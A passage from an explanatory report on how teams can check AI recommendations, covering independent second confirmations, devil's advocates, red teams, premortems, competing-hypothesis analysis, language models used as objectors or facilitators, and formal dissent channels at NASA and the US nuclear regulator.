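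A false match can do serious harm, which is a reason to require more than one person to agree before acting. Suppose a system reports 110 matches, of which 10 are right, and each checker confirms 80% of right matches and 10% of wrong ones. On average, one checker would confirm 8 right matches and 10 wrong ones, so a confirmed match would have a 44% chance of being right. Two independent checkers would both confirm 6.4 right matches and 1 wrong one on average, which raises the chance to 86%. If acting on a wrong match does nine times as much harm as acting on a right one does good, the chance must be above 90% for acting to do more good than harm on average, so two confirmations would still not be enough.

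### Whether the second check is independent

These figures assume the checkers make their mistakes independently. The table shows what happens if they sometimes share a judgement, as in the earlier model of correlated votes.

| Cases with a shared judgement | Right matches both confirm (of 10) | Wrong matches both confirm (of 100) | Chance that a confirmed match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 1 | 86% |
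| One in five | 6.7 | 2.8 | 71% |
| Half | 7.2 | 5.5 | 57% |
| All | 8 | 10 | 44% |

If the second checker copies the first in only one case in five, the number of wrong matches that pass both checks nearly triples. If the second checker always copies the first, the organisation pays for a second person without gaining any accuracy.

The Act requires two people to verify separately, but its explanatory text requires little evidence that they did. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, the two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system. It may be enough for the system to log their separate confirmations automatically, and the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. A log can show that two people pressed a button at different times, but not whether the second saw the first one's answer or looked at the faces.

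Even if the checkers never communicate, difficult cases can mislead both of them. In the London breast-screening study, both original readers had failed to flag 320 of the 723 women who turned out to have cancer. If they had missed those cancers independently, each would have caught only about a third of all the cancers, and they would have disagreed about roughly 80% of the cancers that at least one of them flagged. In the Norwegian programme, the two readers disagreed about 23% of the cancers that screening found. The comparison is rough because the studies counted cancers differently and some of the London cancers may not have been visible yet. But the gap is large, probably because a faint or absent tumour is hard for anyone to see.

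False face matches probably have the same problem. The software selects people who resemble somebody in the database, so its mistakes are often lookalikes who may well fool both checkers. The checkers also start from the same suggestion, as the groups in the reoffending experiment did.

Sharing responsibility can also weaken the check. The first person may rely on the second to catch mistakes, while the second may assume that a trained colleague has already checked carefully. The cockpit survey is consistent with this explanation but did not test it. Fewer than half of the pilots who described continuing an unstable approach said the crew had discussed going around, even though two qualified pilots could see the same instruments.

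An organisation can make the second check more independent by hiding the first checker's answer from the second checker and giving them different evidence. One person might compare the faces while the other checks whether the person in the database could have been there at the time. At the works, one operator could read the probe while the technician tests a hand sample, so that an error in the probe would not affect both checks.

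Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) explain in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that checklists for enforcing the Act's human oversight requirements are simple but may be ineffective, while testing how people actually oversee a system takes far more resources. A modest test of two-person confirmation could plant known false matches among the real ones, with safeguards so that nobody acts on them. If each checker confirms 10% of the false matches, their errors are roughly independent when both confirm 1%, but the second person adds very little when both confirm 8%.

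## Appointing a person to argue against the recommendation

Stop rules and second checks work only if somebody has doubts. When everyone agrees, or the one doubter keeps quiet, a team can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the team's view, whether or not that person disagrees with it. The name comes from the Catholic Church, where an official had to set out every possible argument against a candidate for sainthood.

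### How devil's advocacy works

Intelligence analysts use the method mainly on questions they can't afford to get wrong, especially when they have agreed on the answer for a long time. *Devil's Advocacy*, an online guide, describes the usual steps:

1. State the main judgement, the evidence for it, and the assumptions behind it.
2. Choose the assumptions most open to challenge, including any that nobody has stated.
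3. Check the evidence for errors, gaps and possible deception.
4. Pick out the evidence that could support a different conclusion.
5. Build the strongest case for that conclusion and present it.

The team may then keep its judgement with more confidence, decide that part of it needs further study, or change it.

Suppose the AI at the water works advises ending the daily hand samples, because its predictions matched them on 345 of the past 365 days. The supervisor and the operator want to follow the advice, but the technician doesn't. They have until Friday to decide. The supervisor asks the operator to argue against the change.

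The operator first questions the assumption that a good record over the whole year means a good record on the days that matter. In the log, 14 of the 20 mismatches came within two days of heavy rain. Only 40 days in the year were that close to heavy rain, so the AI was wrong on 35% of them and on about 2% of the rest. The crew decides to keep taking hand samples after rain. The technician had distrusted the AI but couldn't say why, and the exercise turned that distrust into a claim the crew could check.

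UFMCS's *Red Team Handbook*, from a US Army school that taught people to challenge plans, describes a simpler version. The advocate argues for the opposite of the team's position, first from the same evidence and then from new evidence, before looking for faults in the original. Reusing the same evidence is useful because one fact can often support several conclusions. But arguing for the opposite can miss the best alternative. For example, the opposite of ending the samples is keeping all of them, but the crew did better by keeping some.

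### Red teams and premortems

A red team is a separate group that challenges an organisation's thinking. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines it as a team formed to subject plans, ideas and assumptions to rigorous analysis and challenge. It may be permanent or temporary. People often confuse a red team with a red cell, which plays the part of an adversary.

The Ministry warns that red teams take time to set up and may be too slow for fast-moving problems, so much of its handbook covers quick techniques that people can apply to their own work. A three-person night shift can't maintain a red team, but the company that owns the works could, and could ask it to look for mistakes the AI repeats across many sites.

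In a premortem, a method popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, team members imagine that their decision has already failed, and each writes down reasons why. Nobody has to argue the opposing side, so a junior member can raise a concern, such as a cleaned probe, as part of the exercise instead of contradicting the supervisor.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) found that a premortem, in which people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why, lowered their confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it did. That is useful if they were overconfident, but a team that already trusts a good AI too little could end up trusting it even less. A team with a contested recommendation should therefore run the exercise twice, first imagining that it regretted following the advice and then that it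 regretted rejecting it.

### The American attempt after the 1973 war

On 4 October 1973, US intelligence agencies judged a major war between Israel and its Arab neighbours unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked two days later. William Colby, who had become director of central intelligence a month earlier, accepted that the agencies had failed more in interpreting facts than in finding them. He told his staff to develop a regular way of challenging majority views. A summary of their early recommendations said "Everyone wants a challenge mechanism" and predicted disagreement over the details.

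General Daniel Graham, one of Colby's deputies, began experimenting with the role in January 1974, when one of his staff acted as devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. The staff also interviewed current and former managers about making the role permanent, and most opposed it. Some thought that analysts and their supervisors should question judgements while drafting them, before anyone had a finished position to defend. Others said that urgent papers left no time for an advocate, or that playing a role pushed people into extreme positions. One officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary case when the agencies had no reason to think it was correct.

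The staff's proposal, finished in November 1974, listed options ranging from a single temporary challenger to an office as large as the one that oversaw national estimates. The staff acknowledged that managers generally preferred the options least likely to have any effect. In February 1975 Graham's successor, General Samuel Wilson, recommended a compromise in which a senior officer would act as devil's advocate only on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial, or likely to do serious damage if wrong. No known record shows that Colby acted on the recommendation.

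The staff had good reason to consult managers, since the procedure would need their cooperation. But this gave managers a large say in whether to adopt a procedure that would challenge their own work. The idea made more progress after another disaster, the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two days later, George Tenet, by then the director, ordered a "red cell" to be set up to think unconventionally about intelligence questions, and it existed within days. A supervisor who wants a devil's advocate at the works would do better to appoint one for a particular decision than to wait for everyone to agree on a permanent system.

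An experiment in 1976 showed how the choice of objector can go wrong. Presidential advisers who worried that US intelligence agencies were underestimating the Soviet Union got outside experts, known as Team B, to write a competing analysis. The groups that studied air defences and missile accuracy worked constructively with the government's analysts. The group that studied Soviet objectives wrote a long attack on those analysts, which somebody leaked. In 2005 a US commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction called for more contrarian analysis, but warned against groups that only argue for a harder line. A team that always appoints its best-known AI sceptic has a similar problem, because it will hear far more arguments for rejecting the AI's advice than for following it.

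### Israel's permanent objector

Israeli military intelligence set up a permanent devil's-advocate office after 1973. Kuperwasser (2007), a former head of its research division, described the office in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*. The office's staff were experienced officers whom the analysts respected. These officers criticised the analysts' assessments, wrote papers arguing the opposite, and sent the papers directly to the head of military intelligence and other senior decision-makers. They also examined sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thought unlikely.

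The office had seniority, independence and access to top decision-makers, but Hamas still took Israel by surprise on 7 October 2023. According to later Israeli press reports, the head of the office had circulated papers that September questioning the belief that Hamas was deterred. The reports don't make clear whether the office head predicted an invasion or only some kind of escalation. If the reports are accurate, the office raised a relevant objection, but the people who received it did not change their view.

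One reason may be that an objection from someone whose job is to object carries little information by itself. Suppose colleagues who speak only when they have doubts object to half of all wrong judgements and a tenth of right ones. An objection from one of them makes the odds that a judgement is wrong five times as high. A devil's advocate objects to every judgement, so the objection alone leaves the odds unchanged. Only its content can change them, and busy commanders may not study a paper they were expecting.

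At the works, too, a supervisor will soon stop listening to an operator who argues against every AI recommendation. Wilson's conditions would help by limiting the role to decisions where a mistake would be serious. The advocate should also be free to report that the best case against a recommendation was weak.

### Appointed and real dissent in experiments

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared three procedures in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* by giving groups of business students a company's problem to solve. In some groups, half the members made a recommendation and the other half criticised it, as devil's advocates. In others, the critics also proposed a rival plan based on opposite assumptions, and the two sides then debated. The remaining groups sought consensus.

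Structured debate and devil's advocacy both led to better recommendations than consensus did, and structured debate was better than devil's advocacy at bringing out good assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily, and were more willing to work together again. For a crew that shares every night shift, that is a reason to rotate the role of arguing against the recommendation and keep it for important decisions.

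*Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990), a meta-analysis of laboratory studies, found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than unchallenged expert advice. The comparison between devil's advocacy and structured debate was inconclusive. The setting resembles AI advice fairly closely, since people received a recommendation, with or without a critique, from a source that knew more than they did. But the expert was not a machine, and many of the tasks were simple exercises for students.

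Later experiments compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups, all three members had privately favoured the same option, and in others, a minority had favoured a different one. Half the groups of each kind used devil's advocacy. The researchers examined whether groups looked mainly for information that supported the option they preferred. Real disagreement did more to prevent this than devil's advocacy, partly because it made groups less confident.

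*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a devil's advocate's own opinion matters. It compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view the group didn't know, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to believe it. The sincere dissenter stimulated original thought better than all three. In a related experiment, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

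Artner, Girven and Bruce note in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016) that devil's advocacy doesn't always make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes makes them more confident in their preferred answer. A team that has listened politely to the opposing case may feel it has tested its view, even if nobody changed anything as a result.

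These findings are consistent with the earlier ones because the comparisons differ. Devil's advocacy worked better than having no organised challenge, but worse than having a colleague who sincerely disagreed. When a recommendation is contested, the team already has such a colleague. At the works, the supervisor would usually gain more by giving the technician ten uninterrupted minutes and a sampling kit than by appointing someone else to object.

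The supervisor should also avoid telling the technician, "You can be our devil's advocate." The technician believes the objection, and the label may lead the others to treat it as a performance. In the experiment by Nemeth and colleagues, an advocate known to believe the argument still had less effect than a dissenter with no assigned role.

### Comparing several explanations

Devil's advocacy tests one judgement at a time, while analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), another structured technique, compares several. Analysts list every plausible explanation and all the important evidence, mark which evidence counts against each explanation, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is meant to stop people from collecting support for the answer they thought of first.

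For the alarm at the works, a small part of the exercise might look like this:

| Evidence | Chemical spill | Probe changed by cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| No unusual smell at the intake | Against | Fits |
| Nothing unusual at the station upstream | Against | Fits |
| A second probe, which nobody cleaned, shows the same change | Fits | Against |

If the crew only counts the entries, it will blame the cleaning, which has one piece of evidence against it while the spill has two. But many chemicals have little smell, and a spill could have entered the river below the station. Suppose each of those two observations is 80% as likely with a spill as with a faulty probe, while the matching second probe is ten times as likely with a spill. If the pieces of evidence are independent, together they favour a spill by

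0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4 to 1.

The crew would still have to account for how rare spills are. Under ACH guidance, analysts should consider how useful each piece of evidence is, but it is tempting just to count the marks in a column.

Researchers disagree about how well devil's advocacy works. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a doctoral dissertation, reviewed research on 12 structured techniques and reported moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy, brainstorming and analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). It also concluded that weighing evidence seemed to matter more than the main idea behind ACH, looking for evidence against a hypothesis. An experiment with 21 students supported that conclusion.

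Tests with working analysts have been less favourable to ACH. Artner and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment in which ACH reduced confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), but only among people without a professional intelligence background. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts to use ACH or no particular method. Those trained in ACH didn't follow all of its steps. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

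In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami found that analysts who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) were slightly less accurate than those who didn't. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then combining them across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%. A team with time to fill in an ACH matrix could instead ask each member for a probability and average the answers.

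On balance, devil's advocacy has better support than ACH, but mostly from laboratory groups whose members had no shared history and no stake in the result. Evidence from intelligence work is scarce. Artner and colleagues found that agencies weren't routinely measuring how structured techniques affected the quality of their analysis. In a small sample of published intelligence reports, those that used the techniques covered a wider range of outcomes than those that didn't. That is useful, but it doesn't show that their main judgements were more often right. In the dissertation's survey of 80 analysts at one agency, about a third said they never used the techniques.

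### Whether to attack the AI or the majority

When most of the team wants to follow the AI's recommendation, a person appointed to argue against it also argues against the majority. But if most members want to reject it, that person sides with the majority, and nobody has the job of pointing out that the AI might be right.

The objector should argue against whatever the team is about to do. If the supervisor has the final say and is inclined to ignore an alarm, the objector should make the best case for closing the intake, even if the other two people agree with the supervisor. This protects against both over-reliance and under-reliance on the AI. In a team of two, where there is no majority, each person can spend a few minutes arguing the other's side.

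An objector who always argues against the AI's recommendations can do more harm than good if the AI is usually right. Suppose a team would otherwise follow all of the AI's advice, and the objector talks the team out of 60% of the wrong recommendations and 20% of the right ones.

| AI's record in 100 cases | Wrong advice the team now rejects | Right advice the team now rejects | Errors without objector | Errors with objector |
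|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in 80 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| Right in 60 | 24 | 12 | 40 | 28 |

The objector is equally good at spotting mistakes in both rows, but with the better AI there are fewer mistakes to spot and more good advice to spoil. If both kinds of error do equal harm, the objector helps only when

share of wrong advice rejected ÷ share of right advice rejected > right recommendations ÷ wrong recommendations.

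The left side is 3 in both rows, while the right side is 4 in the first row and 1.5 in the second. The team should use how often the AI has been right in disputes rather than how often it has been right overall. In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI was right in only about 62% of disputes.

A persuasive speaker who defeats good recommendations as often as bad ones makes a poor objector. The team should judge the role by what it uncovers, such as a missing input or an untested assumption, not by how often the objector wins.

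### What the objector needs

Colby's advisers disagreed about who should do the job. Richard Shryock, whose office wrote the 1974 proposal, wanted someone without the analysts' preconceptions and thought a different perspective mattered more than deep knowledge. The Israeli office relied on experienced officers. For AI advice, an outsider may be better at asking why everyone trusts the system, but somebody who knows the equipment is more likely to realise that a cleaned probe can give strange readings. On a small team, a colleague from another shift may offer some outside perspective and some knowledge of the equipment. A language model could also take the role, though it would have only the information the team gave it.

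Like an arbiter, the objector needs the data behind the recommendation and a list of information the AI doesn't receive. The AI's explanation is a poor place to start because it focuses on the facts that support the advice. An objector who starts there is likely to argue about those facts and overlook what is missing. If the system allows it, the objector can also change one input at a time to see which ones the advice depends on.

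The objector should also know how sure the team needs to be before it acts. Otherwise the objector might spend an hour showing that an alarm is probably false when the crew should close the intake anyway.

Members' private answers are also useful, especially those from anyone who disagrees with the recommendation. The appointed objector should talk to that person before preparing a case, to avoid missing the best argument and to give a junior member's point a second hearing. If the dissenter has already made the case well, the objector can support it or stand aside.

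Finally, the objector needs a reply. Under Wilson's plan, the devil's advocate would have worked on an assessment from start to finish, and if a mistake could be very damaging, the director would have received a written report. In a small team, the decider can explain how the objection affects the decision, as with any other objection. With 30 minutes before a possible spill reaches the intake, the exercise might be just one colleague asking, "What would make this alarm wrong, and can we check it in time?"

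## Using a language model as objector or facilitator

If nobody on a small team is free or willing to act as objector, the team could give the role to a language model. A model could also facilitate the discussion without defending an answer, for example by summarising what people have said and prompting quiet members for their views.

A person who argues against colleagues may annoy them and still has to work with them afterward. A language model has no standing in the group to lose, and it can reply to each argument within seconds. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, suggest that a model could also offer genuine rather than role-played opposition. That is doubtful, because a model told to object will do so whether the AI recommendation is good or bad, just as a human devil's advocate does.

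### When the objector makes the same mistake as the AI

A model may overlook the flaw in an AI's advice because it would have made the same mistake. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 could pick the better of two responses to a prompt. The models come from different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as they would have if the errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found correlated errors in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

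Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between leading models and small open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The correlation was 0.07, but the small models were right only 66% of the time. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the team asks another model to answer the same questions on its own.

| Second model | AI's mistakes that it disputes (of 10) | Right advice that it disputes (of 90) |
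|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, independent errors | 9 | 9 |
| 90% accurate, correlation of 0.56 | 4 | 4 |
| 66% accurate, correlation of 0.07 | 6 | 30 |

The strong model with correlated errors misses six of the AI's ten mistakes, so its agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The weak model catches slightly more, but five in six of its objections are wrong. A team therefore shouldn't choose an objector just because it differs from the AI.

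Telling the strong model to object every time ensures that it raises an objection, but not necessarily the one that matters. Missing information causes the same problem, since a model that receives only the alarm system's output can't point out that the probe was cleaned.

A second AI that repeats a mistake can also make people more certain of it. Gor and colleagues studied quiz teams that each had two AI teammates. When one AI confirmed the humans' wrong answer and the other suggested the correct one, teams failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time.

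### An early test with GPT-3.5

Chiang and colleagues tested AI objectors on the task from their earlier experiment on predicting reoffending, in which groups had followed an algorithm more readily than individuals did. The 350 participants, in 120 groups, judged eight defendants each. For each defendant, they answered privately, saw an AI's prediction, discussed the case and answered again. The majority's final answer became the group's decision.

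The researchers deliberately gave the AI a blind spot by training it without data on Black defendants who had fewer than ten previous adult crimes. In the cases they chose, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of those defendants and 62.5% of the others.

Twenty-four groups had no objector. The rest had one of four versions, all using GPT-3.5. The objector argued against either the AI's prediction or the group's initial majority. In the simpler versions, it posted three short criticisms at the start and then stayed out of the discussion. The interactive versions went through these steps after each message:

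1. Decide whether the message contained analysis of the case, a question, or neither.
2. If it contained analysis, decide whether it supported the position under attack.
3. If it did, write one or two sentences challenging the reasoning.

Only the interactive objector that argued against the AI's prediction improved accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations compared with no objector (p = 0.047). On a yes-or-no task, that is a gain of at most about seven percentage points, or roughly one more correct answer in every 15 cases. The evidence is weak because, with four designs to compare, the chance that at least one would reach this level of significance by luck could be nearly one in five.

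No version of the objector significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice. Accuracy improved mainly for the kinds of defendants the AI had trained on, rather than for those missing from its training data, where groups most needed help. The objector had received the AI's prediction but no information about this gap. Chiang and colleagues suggest supplying it in future.

The same objector made discussions about 200 words longer and left people less happy with each other. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without an objector. They also rated their own performance lower than people in any other condition did, although their groups were the most accurate. The constant argument may have made them notice how uncertain the task was, or it may just have been unpleasant. A team that judged the tool by how people felt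 about it might drop the only version that seemed to work.

In the chat logs, one objector corrected a group that had mistaken a 21-year-old for a juvenile. Others kept repeating points or posting questions about facts that nobody had, until people ignored or made fun of them.

The versions of the objector that attacked the majority had no clear effect, which seems to conflict with the advice that an objector should attack whatever the team is about to do. But the difference between attacking the majority and attacking the AI's predictions was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.064). The AI was also right in only about 56% of cases, so an objector attacking its predictions had fewer chances to talk the team out of a correct one than it would with a more accurate AI.

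### A facilitator without the answer

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* tested a broader role with a newer model, GPT-5. The researchers put 414 people into 138 groups of three and gave them a hidden-profile task. Each group had to choose the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings from three candidates for a university post. For each candidate, every member saw four ratings that the whole group had and two that nobody else had. The ratings each member saw pointed to a different candidate, so groups began in disagreement.

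In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat without access to the ratings or the right answer. Whenever somebody posted a message, it scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100:

- a summary, if people were discussing several things at once
- a prompt to a quiet member
- a devil's advocate message, if the group was agreeing quickly without considering alternatives

If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote the message. If someone posted in the meantime, the system discarded the draft and started again, to avoid interrupting. Some groups shared one facilitator, while in others each member had one whose messages only they could see.

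With a facilitator, 56.5% of groups agreed unanimously on the right candidate, whether its messages were private or shared, compared with 32.6% of groups without one. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009 for the two kinds of facilitator combined).

A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, so a facilitator could raise the score by improving choices or by ending deadlocks. Readers can use the published odds ratios for unanimous votes to work out how the groups divided.

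| Outcome, of 46 groups each | No facilitator | Private messages | Shared messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Not unanimous | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Among groups that agreed, 65% were right without a facilitator and 69% with one, so most of the improvement came from more groups reaching agreement. The extra agreements were still useful, because about three quarters of them were correct. But a majority vote might have achieved some of the same gain without AI, since two members of some split groups may have favoured the right candidate.

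The experiment also doesn't show which intervention helped, because nearly everyone saw a summary and most also saw a devil's advocate message. Groups with a shared facilitator brought up an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.7 for groups without one. Groups with private facilitators brought up 1.9, too small an increase to distinguish from chance, yet they did equally well.

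Participants preferred the shared facilitator on seven of eight measures, especially the sense of working with it. Some participants with private facilitators disliked that each member received different messages.

A larger experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), gives a reason for caution. In it, 281 groups of five did a hidden-profile task in which they chose a city to host a sporting event. Some groups had a GPT-4o facilitator that posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Others had a human facilitator, a single reminder to share information, or no help.

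Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more facts than groups without help, and more of them heard something new from every member (61%, compared with 39%). But only 23% of the groups with GPT-4o chose the best city, compared with 31% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The extra facts rarely changed which city looked best. If groups had just counted the good and bad points that came up, 63% of those with GPT-4o and 60% of those without would have chosen the best city. Most groups had enough information to choose well but gave too much weight to the good points of their early favourite.

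Differences between the tasks may explain much of the gap between the two experiments. In the city task, every member's own facts favoured the same wrong city, and about 90% of groups ended unanimous, so there were few deadlocks. The GPT-5 facilitator was also a newer model, timed its messages to the conversation, and could challenge an early agreement.

A team that is contesting a recommendation already disagrees, so it is more like the groups choosing a candidate. But those groups were arguing about each other's facts, not about whether to believe an AI. No one has tested whether a language model facilitator helps people judge AI advice, and it could matter that one of the disputed views also comes from a machine.

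### Support for an outnumbered junior member

A model might also help someone who has an objection but is afraid to raise it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested this in 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". They assigned the ranks at random and told the junior that part of the payment depended on the seniors' evaluation, although everyone received the same amount. The groups chose a new team leader and a contractor. Different briefings led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bolder one.

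Each group did one task without AI and the other with GPT-4o, which questioned the majority's view after every eight messages. Both juniors and seniors were more satisfied with the process and the decision when the AI took part. One junior said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Juniors' psychological safety rose from 3.7 to 4.1 on a seven-point scale, but there were only 12 juniors, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Some seniors said they paid less attention to the AI as the discussion went on.

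The same research group then tried having the model post on the junior's behalf (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Amplifying Minority Voices*). The junior sends a private message to the AI, which rewords it and posts it as its own. If the junior has sent nothing, the AI generates an objection, so the seniors can't tell whether a particular objection comes from the junior.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared this relay with an AI that raised only its own objections. The study involved 24 groups, and only the juniors knew about the relay.

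| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI's own objections | AI with relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The relay made juniors feel less safe, although the researchers had designed it to protect them. In interviews, seniors said they gave the AI's messages little weight. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. Juniors lost nothing when seniors ignored an objection the AI had come up with itself, but when seniors ignored a relayed message, the junior who had sent it saw their idea dismissed and couldn't defend it without revealing that it was theirs. Juniors also had to follow two conversations at once and wait for the AI's next turn.

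The relay did not clearly make juniors more active. They posted no more messages than before. They typed more text, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

These two experiments are probably not independent. Both papers report the same mean and standard deviation for juniors' psychological safety when the AI raised its own objections, and some of the interview quotes are nearly the same. The later study seems to include the 12 groups from the earlier one. If so, the relay juniors averaged about 4.8 without AI, and their fall to 3.2 was larger than it appears in the table. The rise in satisfaction when the AI raised its own objections would also come from one set of 12 juniors, not two.

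Final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. The experiments show that people can feel better about a process in which the seniors usually get their way. They can't show whether groups should have listened to the junior more often, because the tasks had no right answer.

The relay also makes a sincere objection look like a machine's routine one, which weakens it, because a sincere dissenter has more influence than someone playing a role. It provides little anonymity in a small crew anyway. If a message at the works mentioned that somebody had cleaned the river probe at ten, everyone would know who had written it. The technician could be protected by removing that detail, but the argument depends on it.

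### What a team could use now

The most promising option is a shared facilitator, visible to everyone, that summarises the facts, prompts quiet members to share what they know, and challenges agreement that forms too quickly. Its success at ending deadlocks has drawbacks as well as benefits for a team that already has a decider or a voting rule, because that team doesn't need unanimity. The team should tell the model to bring out facts and unanswered objections rather than press for agreement.

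If the team wants an objector as well, the model should raise its own objections and let people raise theirs. A nervous junior could prepare privately with a model, then speak in their own name. That use is less like the relay than like the chatbot-guided reflection that improved group discussions in an earlier experiment.

The team should use a different model as objector from the one that gave the advice. It should ask this model to assess the advice before assigning it a side, because a model's answer after being told to object doesn't show whether it would otherwise have agreed. Like a human objector, the model also needs the maintenance log and a list of what the AI that gave the advice leaves out.

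A language model's objections should point to particular evidence. In the quiz matches that Gor and colleagues ran, AI explanations that cited specific clues made people 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. A team member should then have to reply to the objection, because both the seniors in the relay study and the groups with GPT-3.5 found it easy to ignore a machine. Lee and colleagues suggest asking each member for a short response before the vote.

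The team doesn't need an objection to every recommendation. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, studied individuals who judged film reviews with an AI's help. Showing them a second opinion every time made them follow bad advice less often but also reject good advice more often, whether the opinion was presented as a person's or another AI's. When people could ask for a second opinion, those who did followed bad advice less often without rejecting good advice more often, but only if the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. People who choose to ask may differ from those who don't, so this evidence is suggestive at best. It fits a rule that lets any member call in the objector and doesn't make anyone read its comments on advice that everyone has good reason to accept.

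Before relying on such a tool, the works could run it on old alarms with known outcomes and count how many false and true alarms its objections would have led the crew to reject. The experiments with AI objectors and facilitators used typed chat among people who had just met, so the works should also try the tool in a drill. Three people talking over a control panel may not stop to read a screen, and the model can't use anything they say aloud unless someone types it in or the system transcribes it.

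On the night of the alarm, one question might be enough: "Has anyone serviced a sensor since its last reading matched a hand sample?" The technician could answer it without first contradicting the supervisor. A printed checklist could include the same question, and would be cheaper and more reliable than a model for problems the staff already know about. The model is more useful when nobody has thought of the right question beforehand.

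## Recording and escalating dissent

Suppose the technician tells the supervisor about the cleaned probe, the supervisor listens, and the crew closes the intake anyway. The technician can do nothing more by arguing in the room. Without a written record, the three may remember the argument differently within a week, and nobody outside the shift will know it happened.

A dissent channel is a formal route for recording a disagreement or taking it above the team. It is usually too slow to change the immediate decision, but it preserves the objection as the dissenter put it at the time, takes it to someone with more authority or time, and lets people check later who was right. Because an AI system's mistakes can recur, the record may also help the next team that faces the same one.

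*Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of US agencies by the watchdog group POGO, distinguishes channels that only tell leaders about a dissent from those that investigate it and reach a conclusion. Agencies mostly use the second kind for technical disputes, and the water works needs that kind too.

### NASA's joint statement

Under NASA's governance handbook (2020), team members can agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or raise a Formal Dissent. A Formal Dissent is for a disagreement important enough to need a timely decision from higher management, and "vague or unyielding opposition" doesn't qualify. NASA called it a Dissenting Opinion until 2020, according to *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), a presentation from its Goddard centre.

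The interim rules that NASA issued for space flight projects in December 2024 set out the steps:

1. The two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and what they recommend. A representative of each view approves the document.
2. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that.
3. Management gives the dissenter a written decision, which also goes into the project's records.
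4. A dissenter who is still unhappy can appeal, level by level, as far as the head of NASA.

In an emergency, the two sides can present the case orally and complete the paperwork afterwards. The rules set no deadline for an answer. The handbook forbids suppressing dissent or retaliating against dissenters, and managers who reject a dissent must explain why to the dissenter and to their own superiors. Notifying a second level of management also makes it harder for one manager to hide an objection.

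The joint statement would suit the works. The supervisor and the technician could probably agree that the technician cleaned the probe at ten and that the AI doesn't receive the cleaning log. An engineer could then test the remaining question of whether cleaning can produce readings like these.

Some details may have changed, because NASA extended the interim rules only to 31 January 2026 while it prepared a replacement. In May 2026, NASA still listed the handbook among its directives, although it had been due to expire in June 2025.

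### The nuclear regulator's independent panel

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), staff can formally refuse to concur with a document while it is a draft. Once the agency has settled its position, they can file a differing professional opinion. Under the directive that the NRC (2023) issued, nearly all employees and contractors may file one, though contractors may not appeal. The process works like this:

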